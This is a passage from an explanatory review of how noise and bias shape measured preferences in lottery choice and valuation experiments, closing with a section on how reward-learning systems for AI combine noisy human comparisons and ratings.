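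This would explain why Tversky and colleagues found that people underpriced the P-bet, but in the Warwick experiment people overpriced it slightly. Loomes and Pogrebna note that the model could explain the overpricing if people start both searches from the top prize. The person in the example would then search down from £12 for the P-bet and stop near £9.

The size of the overpricing is a bigger problem. People took £11 over the $-bet 85% of the time, so few of them should have found £18 hard to compare with it. If someone who values the $-bet at £7 starts at £50, moves down £1 at a time and has a 1.5% chance of mistakenly stopping too early at each step, their stated values average between £18 and £19, but with a standard deviation of nearly £15, more than three times what people showed.

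Loomes and Pogrebna tested the model in another way. If people find a price through a series of choices, those whose choices imply a high value for a bet should also state a high value for it, even if everyone's stated values are too high. The table shows how closely the rankings of the same people on different measures matched, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation |
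|---|---|
| Value of the $-bet by choice and as stated | 0.165 |
| Value of the P-bet by choice and as stated | 0.308 |
| Stated values of the $-bets from the two experiments | 0.915 |
| Stated values of the P-bets from the two experiments | 0.846 |
| Gap between the $-bet and the P-bet, by choice and as stated | 0.005 |
| Stated gap in one pair and stated gap in the other | 0.889 |

The second group of participants also stated values for the bets from the first experiment, so the table can compare two $-bets and two P-bets. Someone who stated a high value for one $-bet nearly always stated a high value for the other. But the difference between someone's stated values for the $-bet and the P-bet was unrelated to the corresponding difference in their choices. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that valuing a bet is a different mental process from choosing, rather than a series of choices.

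Some of the difference in correlations could come from measurement. Values worked out from choices could not go far outside £3.50 to £11.50, which hid some differences between people. Each participant also made these choices for only one pair of bets, so choice-based values for two similar long shots could not be compared to see how reliable they are. Even so, the values from choices agreed well with direct choices between the bets, so they can't have been mostly error.

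### Starting from the prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic's account, in which people start from the prize and adjust downwards too little, fits the averages well. The table shows the five bets that people valued in the second experiment. The last column shows how far the average stated value falls below the top prize, as a share of how far the average value by choice falls below it. If people adjusted fully, this share would be 100%.

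| Bet | Average value by choice | Average stated value | Adjustment made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 chance of £50 | £6.55 | £18.32 | 73% |
| 0.3 chance of £40 | £7.22 | £15.74 | 74% |
| 0.8 chance of £40 | £25.12 | £29.02 | 74% |
| 0.7 chance of £15 | £8.64 | £9.76 | 82% |
| 0.8 chance of £12 | £8.18 | £8.87 | 82% |

For three very different bets, people make a very similar proportion of the adjustment needed. Someone who starts at £40 needs to go down by about £15 for a 0.8 chance of winning and by about £33 for a 0.3 chance. Making only about three-quarters of that adjustment leaves the price nearly £4 too high for the 0.8 chance and more than £8 too high for the 0.3 chance. The comparison is rough because, for three of the bets, the choices and stated values came from different groups.

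A simple version of this account still fails for individuals. If each person stopped short by their own fixed proportion, those who stated high values for the $-bet should also have stated high values for the P-bet. Loomes and Pogrebna found only weak rank correlations between the two values, 0.405 in one pair of bets and 0.282 in the other. Random error can't explain these weak correlations, since the stated values of the two P-bets agreed closely. People seem to be consistent in how they value long shots and in how they value safe bets, but the two are only weakly related.

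### Where people look when they set a price

If asking for an answer in money makes people give too much weight to prizes, they may also look at prizes more when they set a price. *Attentional shifts and preference reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel, 2021) tested this by tracking the eye movements of 59 students. Thirty of them stated the lowest price at which they would sell each of 120 lotteries. The other 29 ranked the same lotteries, in sets of six, by how much they wanted to play them. Both groups then chose between a P-bet and a $-bet in 60 pairs.

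| | Pricing group | Ranking group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the $-bet | 29% | 33% |
| Priced or ranked the $-bet higher | 69% | 25% |
| Reversals of both kinds | 36% | 18% |
| Looks at prizes for each look at probabilities, when choosing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Looks at prizes for each look at probabilities, when pricing or ranking | 1.42 | 0.73 |

The two groups looked at the lotteries in much the same way when choosing but differently when evaluating them. People looked more at the prizes when pricing and more at the probabilities when ranking. The ranking screen showed six lotteries at once and the pricing screen only one, which could have affected where people looked. But the result was similar when the experimenters counted only eye movements that stayed within a single prize or probability.

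The type of reversal changed too. In the pricing group, people reversed after 47% of P-bet choices and 5% of $-bet choices, compared with 9% and 46% in the ranking group. These rates exaggerate the imbalance in the ranking group, because people chose the $-bet only a third of the time. Of all answers in that group, about 5% were standard reversals and 13% were non-standard.

The two-error-rate model can reproduce the ranking group's answers exactly, with 76% of true preferences favouring the P-bet, a choice error rate of 18% and a ranking error rate of 1%. An exact fit is weak evidence, but these error rates are much more believable than those for the 1971 students, and the choice error rate is close to the rate usually found when people repeat their choices. The model can't fit the pricing group with any sensible error rates, because most choices favoured the P-bet while most prices favoured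 the $-bet. So noise could explain the reversals when people ranked the lotteries, but not when they priced them.

Attention explains much less of the overpricing. The students had first answered 32 unrelated choice questions, which the experimenters used to estimate each student's attitude to risk and the value of every lottery. Compared with these estimates, students overpriced $-bets by an average of €4.41 and P-bets by €1.18. Each extra look at a $-bet's prize was associated with a price 3.4 cents higher. At about nine looks per lottery, that is 30 cents, or 7% of the overpricing. Looking more at a $-bet's probability was also associated with a higher price, which we would not expect if only the prize mattered. How a student divided their looks between prizes and probabilities did not predict when they would reverse.

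The amounts of overpricing are less certain than the change in where people looked. People's payment, as under Tversky and colleagues' rule, depended only on the order of their prices. The estimated values also depend on the choice questions and on the assumption that utility is a power of the amount won. If the estimates overstated people's caution, all their prices would look too high.

### Dividing reversals between noise and bias

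The same research group has developed a model that includes both noise and bias. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani test it in five experiments in *Stochastic choice and preference reversals* (2021). As in the eye-tracking study, they estimate each person's utilities from separate choices, so the reversals they want to explain don't affect the values they judge the prices against.

They conclude that noisy choices, attitudes to risk and the design of the experiment can produce some apparent anomalies without any bias. They do find a bias in selling prices, but only for long shots. This matches the large overpricing of $-bets in the other two experiments, though both also showed slight overpricing of P-bets.

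An earlier version of the paper reports that a larger bias strengthens the usual imbalance, while greater risk aversion strengthens the opposite one. The two-error-rate model can help explain the second result. In that model, non-standard reversals are more common than standard ones if most people prefer the P-bet and make more errors in choosing than in ranking. Greater risk aversion raises the share who prefer the P-bet, which widens the gap between the two kinds of reversal.

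In the same version, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani say that previous research has underestimated the usual pattern. This makes sense if noise alone would have produced more non-standard reversals than standard ones. The bias must then offset that imbalance before standard reversals can outnumber non-standard ones, so comparing the results with an even split understates the bias's effect.

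### A settled value behind a biased price

Random error can't explain most of the reversals, but people could still have settled values. Suppose each person has one value for each bet and chooses according to it, with some noise. Suppose also that when they state a value, they add a small random error that averages out and a bias that depends on the person and the type of bet. The same people would then overvalue both long shots, which matches the high correlations. A large bias for long shots would also produce many standard reversals and almost no non-standard ones.

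This account can also explain why stated values were so weakly related to choices, but only if the bias varies widely between people. If we ignore random error and assume that people's biases are unrelated to their settled values, a correlation of 0.165 means that the standard deviation of biases for the $-bet is about six times that of settled values. Settled values would then explain only about 3% of the variance in stated values for the $-bet, and about 9% for the P-bet. The true shares are probably higher, because values inferred from choices contain error, but a person's stated value for the $-bet would still be a poor guide to their settled value.

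Once the noise is averaged out, it is hard to tell whether people are giving a biased report of a settled value or constructing an answer when asked. Constructed answers can be consistent too. Someone who always starts from the prize and adjusts by a similar amount will give similar answers each time, even with no price in mind beforehand. So consistent stated values are evidence against random error, but not against construction.

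In the ranking experiment, rankings agreed with choices 82% of the time, which gives some support to the idea that people have settled values for lotteries. If people formed new preferences for each task, we would have no reason to expect such close agreement. But ranking lotteries is much like choosing between them, and people may construct their answers the same way in both tasks.

Choices could be biased even though they agree with rankings. If people truly valued the 0.25 chance of £50 at £18.32, their choices would be the biased answers, because they gave up the bet for much smaller sums. Repeating the questions shows that answers in the two tasks settle on different values, but more repetition can't establish which value, if either, people held before they were asked.

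## Does the choice of error model change conclusions about risk preferences?

To say that someone overprices a long shot, a researcher has to know what the long shot is worth to that person. Loomes and Pogrebna worked this out from each person's repeated choices. Most researchers have too few answers for that, so they fit a core theory and an error model to a set of different choices and calculate the value from the fitted model. If a different error model changes that value, the estimate of how much the person overprices the long shot changes too.

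### The same choices, two verdicts

Suppose someone chooses between £9 for certain and a 0.8 chance of £12, and later between a 0.25 chance of £9 and a 0.2 chance of £12. The prizes are the same in both pairs, but each chance of winning in the second is a quarter of that in the first. In expected utility theory, this divides both expected utilities by four and leaves their order unchanged, so anyone who takes the sure £9 should also take the 0.25 chance of £9. Many people take the sure £9 but then choose the 0.2 chance of £12. This pattern, called the common ratio effect, is a form of the Allais paradox, which prompted many of the alternatives to expected utility theory.

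With Fechnerian error, however, a person who obeys expected utility theory will often switch too. Suppose the advantage of the sure £9 equals one standard deviation of the noise, so the person takes it 84% of the time. In the second pair the advantage is a quarter of a standard deviation, so the person takes the chance of £9 only 60% of the time. About 34% of their pairs of answers then show the common ratio effect, and 10% show the opposite switch. If the person instead draws a preference ordering at random for each choice, and every ordering obeys expected utility theory, the two kinds of switch must be equally common. Choice rates of 84% and 60% are therefore consistent with expected utility theory under Fechnerian error but not under random preferences.

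Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, think random preference is the better noisy version of expected utility theory, because when an independent error attaches to each lottery as a whole, the values a person acts on at any moment almost never have the expected utility form. Their point has some force, but a defender of Fechnerian error could answer that the noise is a mistake in comparing two lotteries, which we would not expect to obey the theory.

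The ranking of rival theories also depends on the error model. In *Models of Stochastic Choice and Decision Theories*, Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2007) combined seven theories of decision with five error models, including a tremble, Fechnerian error and random utility. Both the theories' estimated parameters and their ranking by fit differed significantly across error models. All seven theories fitted significantly better with a Fechnerian error that varied in size and stayed within limits or, in a problem with several stages, with random utility.

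A study that uses only one error model therefore tests each core theory jointly with that error model, which can improve or worsen the theory's fit. Rank-dependent theory, in which people weight prizes by distorted probabilities, could account for the 84% and 60% above even with random preference as the error model, but it would do so by attributing a distortion to someone who, in the example, has none. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, tried to separate the effects of core theory and error model by combining expected utility and rank-dependent theory with various mixtures of random preference, Fechnerian error and trembles. They estimated the models on data from two samples of 46 people. Butler and colleagues cite this work as further evidence that Fechnerian error predicts too many clearly inferior choices,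 a problem that changing the core theory would not necessarily fix.

### Asking for values instead

McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) proposed a way round the problem, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid describe. Participants state two sums of money instead of choosing between lotteries. For the lotteries above, the first is the sure sum that is as good as a 0.8 chance of £12. The second is the prize that would make a 0.25 chance of winning it as good as a 0.2 chance of £12. Under expected utility theory, the two sums should be equal, while the common ratio effect implies that the second should be larger. The experimenter can compare their averages or count how often each is larger.

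McGranaghan and colleagues found little sign of the common ratio effect in their aggregate data, but large differences between individuals. People whose valuations showed the effect were also more likely to show it in their choices, which suggests that the valuations measured something real. They concluded that there was no systematic effect, which goes against most earlier work. In a recent survey by Blavatskyy and colleagues, 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with the effect.

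Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that valuations have their own bias. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the money won, and their judgements of utility contain an error with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the second task, the utility of the stated sum is multiplied by a chance of one quarter, so the same error changes that utility by four times as much. The stated sum is the square of its utility, so a positive error raises it by more than an equal negative error lowers it. The stated sum therefore averages about £7.72 in the first task and £8.32 in the second, although the median is £7.68 in both.

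Comparing averages would show a common ratio effect in this person, even though they obey expected utility theory exactly. Comparing how often each sum is larger avoids the bias here, but only because the errors are symmetric. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, under less restrictive assumptions about the noise, expected utility theory is compatible with a very wide range of valuations. This weakens the case for valuation tests, but it doesn't explain McGranaghan and colleagues' result, because the bias in the example creates a common ratio effect rather than hiding one.

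They propose returning to choices and asking only which option the person picks more than half the time. Expected utility theory then requires the same majority in both pairs, as with 84% and 60%. Under this stricter test, 41% of the 143 studies show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, each appears in 10% of cases. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the questions, because earlier experimenters picked prizes and probabilities from a narrow region where the effect is common, and it fades outside that region.

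The stricter test is valid for one person with Fechnerian error, but it can mislead when a study pools people with different preferences. Suppose everyone in a group obeys expected utility theory, but 63% prefer the sure £9 by 1.2 standard deviations of noise and 37% prefer the 0.8 chance of £12 by 3. The group takes the sure sum 56% of the time in the first pair, but takes the chance of £9 only 47% of the time in the second, where the chances of winning are divided by four. The majority flips because people with strong preferences almost never err in the first pair, so the division changes the two subgroups' choices by different amounts. Some of the 41% could have arisen this way.

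The same problems arise in research on preference reversals. Noise can raise average prices, as it does average valuations here, which is a good reason for Loomes and Pogrebna's use of medians. Grouping participants can also create a conflict between majorities that no individual has, so it matters that they sorted each participant separately.

### Noise that looks like distorted probabilities

Cumulative prospect theory explains several patterns in risky choice by assuming that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Random errors can produce similar effects if they keep a lottery's perceived value between its worst and best prizes. Blavatskyy reports that his 2007 theory, which includes such errors but no probability weighting, produces the common ratio effect and the "fourfold pattern", in which people seek risk for unlikely gains and likely losses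 but avoid it for likely gains and unlikely losses.

Suppose someone cares only about average winnings but judges the value of each lottery with a normally distributed error. The error has a standard deviation of £10 and can't take the judged value outside the lottery's range of payoffs.

| Lottery | Average winnings | Average judged value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 chance of £100 | £5 | £10.09 |
| 0.25 chance of £100 | £25 | £25.18 |
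| 0.5 chance of £100 | £50 | £50.00 |
| 0.75 chance of £100 | £75 | £74.82 |
| 0.95 chance of £100 | £95 | £89.91 |

An economist who ignored the error would say that this person treats a 5% chance as 10% and a 95% chance as 90%. If the £100 is a loss, the same figures apply with a minus sign, which completes the fourfold pattern. The person would pay about £10 to avoid a 5% chance of losing £100 but would rather face a 95% chance of the loss than pay £95.

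Majority choices would not expose the mistake. The person would choose the 0.05 chance of £100 over a sure £8 about 55% of the time, because the bottom of the range cuts off many of the low errors. The scatter in the person's judgements would reveal the noise. If their errors shrank to £1, their judged value of the 0.05 chance would return to £5, whereas someone who really distorted the probability would still overvalue it.

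Distorted probabilities can't fully replace an error model either. By themselves, they can't explain why Butler and colleagues' $-bet seemed noisier than the P-bet when compared with sure sums but less noisy when compared with small chances of £60. Distorting a bet's chance of winning changes its value by the same amount in both series of comparisons.

### Why very cautious people can look less cautious

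The error model also affects how cautious a person seems, even if everyone accepts expected utility theory. Suppose the P-bet offers a 0.8 chance of £12 and the $-bet a 0.25 chance of £50. Utility is again the amount won raised to the power *a*, so a lower *a* means more caution. The table shows how far the P-bet is ahead for four people who all prefer it.

| a | Lead in expected utility | Lead after dividing utility by a | Lead in certainty equivalents |
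|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 1.0 | £1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.0 | £4.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 2.9 | £5.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 6.6 | £1.3 |

Dividing a person's utilities by a positive number changes none of their preferences, and economists use both the divided and undivided versions of this function. But under Fechnerian error, choice probabilities depend on how large the lead in utility is relative to the noise, so the division changes the predicted choices. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for everybody, the undivided version predicts that these four people choose the P-bet 75%, 84%, 81% and 74% of the time. The divided version predicts 84%, 98%, and almost 100% for the last two. As *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, people choose the P-bet less often in the undivided version and more often in the divided one.

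Dividing by *a* amounts to assuming that people with a lower *a* have less noise. This affects the results when a researcher uses the same noise level for a whole group, as is often necessary when each person gives few answers. Estimating the noise separately for each person removes the difference, because each estimate adjusts to offset the division.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, call a model monotone if the probability of choosing an option moves in only one direction as the preference parameter changes. They show that the usual way of adding random error to utility can sharply violate this condition, both in models of risk and in models of how people value the future. They warn that researchers may then be unable to identify a person's preference, or may estimate it with a bias.

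In the undivided version above, someone who chooses the P-bet 75% of the time could have an *a* of 0.70 or 0.12. A person with an *a* of 0.70 values the $-bet at about £7. A person with an *a* of 0.12 values it at less than a tenth of a penny and the P-bet at about £1.80, yet under the model still takes the $-bet one time in four. More questions would help distinguish the two people. Offered £5 for certain or the P-bet, the first should take the money about 7% of the time and the second about 55%.

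The divided version is monotone for these bets, but only because a losing ticket pays nothing. The function can be extended to zero and negative values of *a*, which describe still more cautious people (at zero, utility is the logarithm of the money). If a losing ticket paid £2, the predicted share of P-bet choices would be 67% at *a* = 0.5 and 74% at zero, but would fall to 58% at −1 and 51% at −3, so the most cautious people would choose almost at random. Butler and colleagues mention that some researchers attach the error to certainty equivalents instead of utilities. This doesn't make the predictions monotone either, because the lead in money also rises and then falls (last column of the table).

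Random preference avoids the difficulty because the size of the utility difference between the bets plays no role. With the original bets, an ordering favours the P-bet if *a* is below about 0.815 and the $-bet if *a* is above it, so the probability of choosing the P-bet is the chance of drawing an *a* below that value. Making someone more cautious shifts their whole distribution of *a* downwards, which can only raise that chance.

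### Dividing by the range of prizes

Nathaniel Wilcox proposed a repair that keeps Fechnerian error. In his contextual utility model of 2011, which Butler and colleagues set out, the person judges the difference between two lotteries against the range of prizes in that pair:

probability of choosing X over Y = F(λ × [V(X) − V(Y)] ÷ [u(best prize) − u(worst prize)])

Here F is a cumulative distribution function, such as that of the normal distribution, and λ is higher for more precise people. Multiplying all utilities by a constant has no effect, because the constant cancels.

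For the P-bet and the $-bet, the range runs from nothing to £50, and the P-bet's lead becomes 0.8 × 0.24ᵃ − 0.25, which rises steadily as *a* falls. With λ at 5, the four people in the table choose the P-bet 59%, 76%, 91% and 99% of the time, so a more cautious person now always chooses the P-bet more often. Bruner (2008) derives the testable prediction that errors should become rarer as risk aversion increases.

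Contextual utility also explains why a long shot seems noisier than a safe bet when people compare each with sure sums. Butler and colleagues paired each of two bets, a 0.25 chance of £40 and a 0.65 chance of £10, with sure sums of up to £10. The range of prizes is £40 with the long shot and £10 with the safe bet, so a £4 rise in the sure sum affects choices of the safe bet much more. If λ is 5 and *a* is 0.8, as in their illustration, raising the sum from £4 to £8 should cut choices of the safe bet from 80% to 18%, but choices of the long shot only from 68% to 45%.

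The model fails when the alternatives are small chances of £60, because the range is then £60 for both bets and the model reduces to ordinary Fechnerian error with equal noise. Under the model, raising the chance of £60 from 10% to 20% should cut choices of either bet by about 20 percentage points. In the experiment, choices of the $-bet fell faster than choices of the P-bet. Among participants whose P-bet was a 0.65 chance of £10, 74% shifted in the direction that basic Fechnerian error can't explain, and 15% shifted the opposite way. Among those whose P-bet was a 0.9 chance of £10, the figures were 72% and 13%.

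Contextual utility does not settle the argument about the common ratio effect either. Prizes range from nothing to £12 in both pairs, so dividing by that range still leaves the difference in expected utility in the second pair at a quarter of that in the first. A person who obeys expected utility theory will therefore still appear to violate it.

Two other models reproduced both of Butler and colleagues' patterns. One was random preference, with *a* spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.5, and the other was Blavatskyy's 2009 model. Blavatskyy's model is also monotone for the P-bet and $-bet in the table, and in its simplest form it predicts P-bet choices of 56%, 68%, 80% and 93%. Butler and colleagues say that their evidence can't decide between the two models. They also matched only the general shape of the results, using convenient parameters, which is an easier test than fitting every participant's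 answers.

### What happens to the estimated pricing bias

Suppose someone chooses the P-bet over the $-bet 75% of the time and prices the $-bet at £11. The table shows how much of that price would count as overpricing under each error model, with the same settings as before.

| Error model | Estimated a | Value of the $-bet | Overpricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fechnerian, higher solution | 0.70 | £6.98 | £4.02 |
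| Contextual utility | 0.51 | £3.35 | £7.65 |
| Blavatskyy's 2009 model | 0.39 | £1.37 | £9.63 |
| Fechnerian, lower solution | 0.12 | under 1p | £11.00 |

The choices and the price are the same in every row. With many choices, a researcher could also estimate the amount of noise and would soon rule out the last row. But different models can still give different results with more data, as Blavatskyy and Pogrebna found when their estimates differed significantly from one model to another. Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel used this type of calculation to get their figure of €4.41 for the overpricing of $-bets, and a different error model could well change it by a euro or more.

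Loomes and Pogrebna's figures depend much less on the choice of error model. They are based on each bet's stochastic indifference point, which is about the same under most error models. Under symmetric Fechnerian error, contextual utility and Blavatskyy's 2009 model, it equals the true certainty equivalent, however much noise there is. Adding a tremble doesn't move it, and under random preference it is the median of the person's certainty equivalents. Errors bounded by the lottery's best and worst prizes could shift it, but for a long shot they would shift it upwards. People's true value for the $-bet would then be even lower than their choices implied, and further from the value they stated.

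## How do reward-learning systems combine noisy choices and noisy ratings?

Engineers who train AI systems also have to infer values from noisy answers. It is often hard to write down exactly what a robot or a chatbot should aim for, so they ask people to judge examples of its behaviour and fit a reward function, which scores how good each example is. The system then learns to behave in ways that earn a high reward. This method is called reward learning. Because nobody states the reward itself, the method needs a model of how a reward turns into an answer and how often the answer is wrong.

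### One reward, two kinds of noise

Many systems ask people to choose the better of two examples, A and B. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, the usual model is:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and reward-learning researchers often call it Boltzmann rationality. β measures how sharply people respond to a difference in reward. At β = 0, they choose at random. At β = 1, they pick the better example 73% of the time when its reward is 1 unit higher, and 95% of the time when it is 3 units higher. This is Fechnerian error with a logistic curve instead of the normal curve used in Thurstone's older model. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019) note in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* that the two models give similar results in practice.

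For ratings, the usual model is:

rating of A = a + b × r(A) + error

The error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Here, a and b convert rewards into points on the rating scale.

If all the errors are independent, the probability of the whole set of answers (the joint likelihood) is a product of two parts:

L = ∏ 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β[r(winner) − r(loser)])) × ∏ (1/σ) φ((t − a − b × r(rated item)) ÷ σ)

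The first product covers the choices and the second covers the ratings. Here t is the stated rating and φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Joint estimation finds the rewards and noise levels that maximize L. Both products use the same rewards, but each kind of answer has its own noise, β for choices and σ for ratings. Lichtenstein and Slovic's null model has the same structure, with one preference and two error rates.

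### What choices alone cannot identify

Choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by a difference in reward. Adding 10 to every reward changes no probability, and neither does doubling every reward and halving β. So we can't tell from choices how good the items are overall, or whether a person has strong preferences and answers carelessly or has weak preferences and answers carefully. Choices also contain no information about a, b or σ.

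The comparisons must also link all the items. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that most studies of image quality compare only different versions of the same picture. Each picture then has its own scale, and the data don't show whether a blurred portrait is better than a grainy landscape.

Numerical ratings fill these gaps. We can measure rewards in rating points by setting a = 0 and b = 1, and β is then the sharpness of choice per rating point. But σ is hard to estimate if each item has only one rating and its reward can take any value. Setting every reward equal to its rating leaves no rating errors, so the likelihood grows without limit as σ shrinks towards zero, whatever people chose. Rating an item more than once prevents this if the ratings differ, because its reward cannot equal both.

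Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings help less. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) treat a thumbs-up as a choice of the item over some threshold. In their model, every probability stays the same if all the values and the threshold are multiplied by some number and the precision of both ratings and comparisons is divided by it. The data can therefore show how precise ratings are relative to comparisons, but not how precise either is on its own.

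Goldberger and Rudi fix the scale by assuming how widely the items' values vary. They can then calculate the precision of comparisons from how often people put two random items in the right order. If the values have a standard deviation of 1, a success rate of 80% gives a precision of about 1, and 70% gives about 0.5. But in matters of taste nobody can observe the right order, so the success rate has to come from another source.

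### How much each answer counts

Fisher information measures how much an answer narrows down an unknown quantity. With plenty of data, the variance of the best estimate is about 1 divided by the total information. For the difference in reward between two items, with rewards measured in rating points:

- information from one comparison = β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better item
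- information from two ratings, one of each item = 1 ÷ (2σ²)

| Answers | True difference 0 | True difference 1 | True difference 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Two ratings, σ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two ratings, σ = 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

When the difference is 1, two ratings are worth about two and a half comparisons if σ is 1, one comparison if σ is about 1.6, and less than two thirds of a comparison if σ is 2. When σ is about 1.6, the ratings put the items in the right order only 67% of the time, compared with 73% for the comparison, but they make up for it by also showing how far apart the items are.

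We learn little from comparisons between items that are far apart in value, because people almost always give the expected answer. This is a reason to use ratings to sort items roughly and comparisons to order those that are close in value.

The noise levels also determine how much weight comparisons and ratings get when they conflict. Suppose β is 1 and people choose A over B in seven of ten comparisons, but a single pair of ratings scores B one point higher than A. The comparisons alone imply that A is better by 0.85. Adding the ratings lowers this estimate to 0.51 if σ is 1, but only to 0.75 if σ is 2.

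An engineer can make this decision without noticing. Reward models usually learn by minimising a loss, which is the squared error for ratings and the negative logarithm of the choice probability for comparisons. Maximising L is the same as minimising the sum of these two losses, with the squared errors multiplied by 1 ÷ (2σ²). An engineer who adds the losses without this multiplier has assumed that σ is about 0.71. If σ is really 2, the ratings get eight times too much weight.

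### Measuring the two noise levels

In theory, ratings contain more detail than comparisons, since two ratings also show which item is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested whether this makes ratings the better choice in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They randomly assigned each person either to state a number for every item or to pick the item with the larger number from each pair. They then used the stated numbers to rank the two items in each pair, counting a tie as half an error.

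| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
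| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so the errors there are disagreements between people.

Comparing items was more accurate than scoring them in every task. If people compared two items by privately scoring each one, ranking the items by their stated scores should have been about as accurate. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare in this way, and Loomes and Pogrebna reached a similar conclusion about choosing and valuing lotteries. Carelessness could partly explain the difference, since everyone received 20 cents however well they answered, and giving a number takes more thought than clicking on an item.

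If all the pairs in a task were equally hard, these error rates would mean that scoring ages was about 1.2 times as noisy as comparing them. The ratio would be about 1.7 for circles and piano notes and more than nine for distances, so no fixed ratio would suit all of these tasks.

Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee better estimates, because a comparison doesn't measure the size of a difference. Shah and colleagues therefore estimated the true numbers in three tasks, using the answers of five randomly chosen people at a time from each group. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three. Their squared error was also much smaller for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and somewhat smaller for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), but for spelling mistakes the two methods' errors were almost equal (0.358 against 0.350).

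Shah and colleagues also proved that, as the number of answers grows, the errors from comparisons and ratings eventually shrink at the same rate. With enough data, which method is better therefore depends on the two noise levels and how widely the items vary, not on the size of the study. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) contains a similar result. The theorem is less useful for finding exactly where one method overtakes the other, because its upper limit on the error from comparisons is at least 400,000 times its lower limit. Shah and colleagues advise measuring both noise levels first, on a few questions with known answers.

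Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues combined ratings and comparisons in one model. The model includes a personal bias and random error in each observer's ratings, and a linear formula relates the rating scale to the comparison scale. They chose the unit of quality so that 75% of observers prefer an image that is one unit better. Noise levels differed between tasks and datasets, but in studies of image and video quality, people generally confused items more often when rating them than when comparing them. In simulations based on typical answering times, comparisons gave better estimates on average for the same amount of work.

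They also warn that an image that scores 4 out of 5 in one experiment could score 2 in another, because the training and the range of distortions differ. Something similar happened when Blavatskyy and Köhler changed the range of prices people could state for a lottery. Fitting a separate a and b for each experiment can correct for this, as long as everyone's ratings shift in the same way.

### One formula for many kinds of answer

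Besides choosing and rating, people can guide a robot by demonstrating a task, pushing its arm away or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating all of these as choices, often implicit, that depend on the reward. For example, a person who stops a robot after ten seconds has chosen that moment over every other moment they could have stopped it. The probability of each option is then proportional to exp(β × its reward), which reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula when there are two options.

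*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier researchers usually used the shared formula with one β for every type of feedback, often by leaving β out, which sets it to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues instead fitted a separate β for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They gave people a known goal, asked for feedback that served it, and found the β that made this feedback most probable. Berg and colleagues used spinning wheels for a similar purpose with lotteries.

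In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues' system learned about the reward from five answers at a time in small grid worlds. When the simulated people were very noisy, fitting β led to much better decisions than setting it to 1, and to nearly the same decisions as knowing the true β. If β can't be measured, they recommend guessing low, because a high value makes the system give too much weight to people's mistakes.

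The noise level also affects which type of feedback is worth requesting. When all types had the same high β, demonstrations were the most informative, but at a low β comparisons were better. A demonstration is a choice from a huge number of options, many of which reveal little about the reward. A noisy person often picks one of these, whereas a comparison can leave them out.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five goals. The researchers deliberately made the controls slippery, so demonstrating was hard. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, and most when the system could pick which type of feedback to request. It made little difference for comparisons alone, because people answered them almost perfectly. Because the study is tiny and one task was deliberately difficult, it mainly shows that people's noise can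 differ enough between tasks to matter. People may also be more consistent when they pursue an assigned goal than when they consult their own preferences.

### Joint models in 2025 and 2026

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six types of feedback, including comparisons and ratings from 1 to 10, in ten simulated environments. Most of these involved controlling a walking or swimming robot. A program generated the feedback from the true reward, with up to 10,000 short clips of behaviour for each type. They trained a separate reward model on each type, using squared error for ratings and the Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons.

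One version of the combination averaged the predictions of the six models. A second version gave more weight to a feedback type when several models trained on it made similar predictions. The combination matched the best single type in the HalfCheetah environment, but in Walker2d it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggested that combining only some of the types works better than combining all six.

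Each reward model learned from only one kind of answer, so this is not joint estimation, and the results provide little evidence about whether a joint likelihood would work. It would also be hard to judge a joint likelihood by the robots' performance, because Metz and colleagues found only a weak link between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the robot then did.

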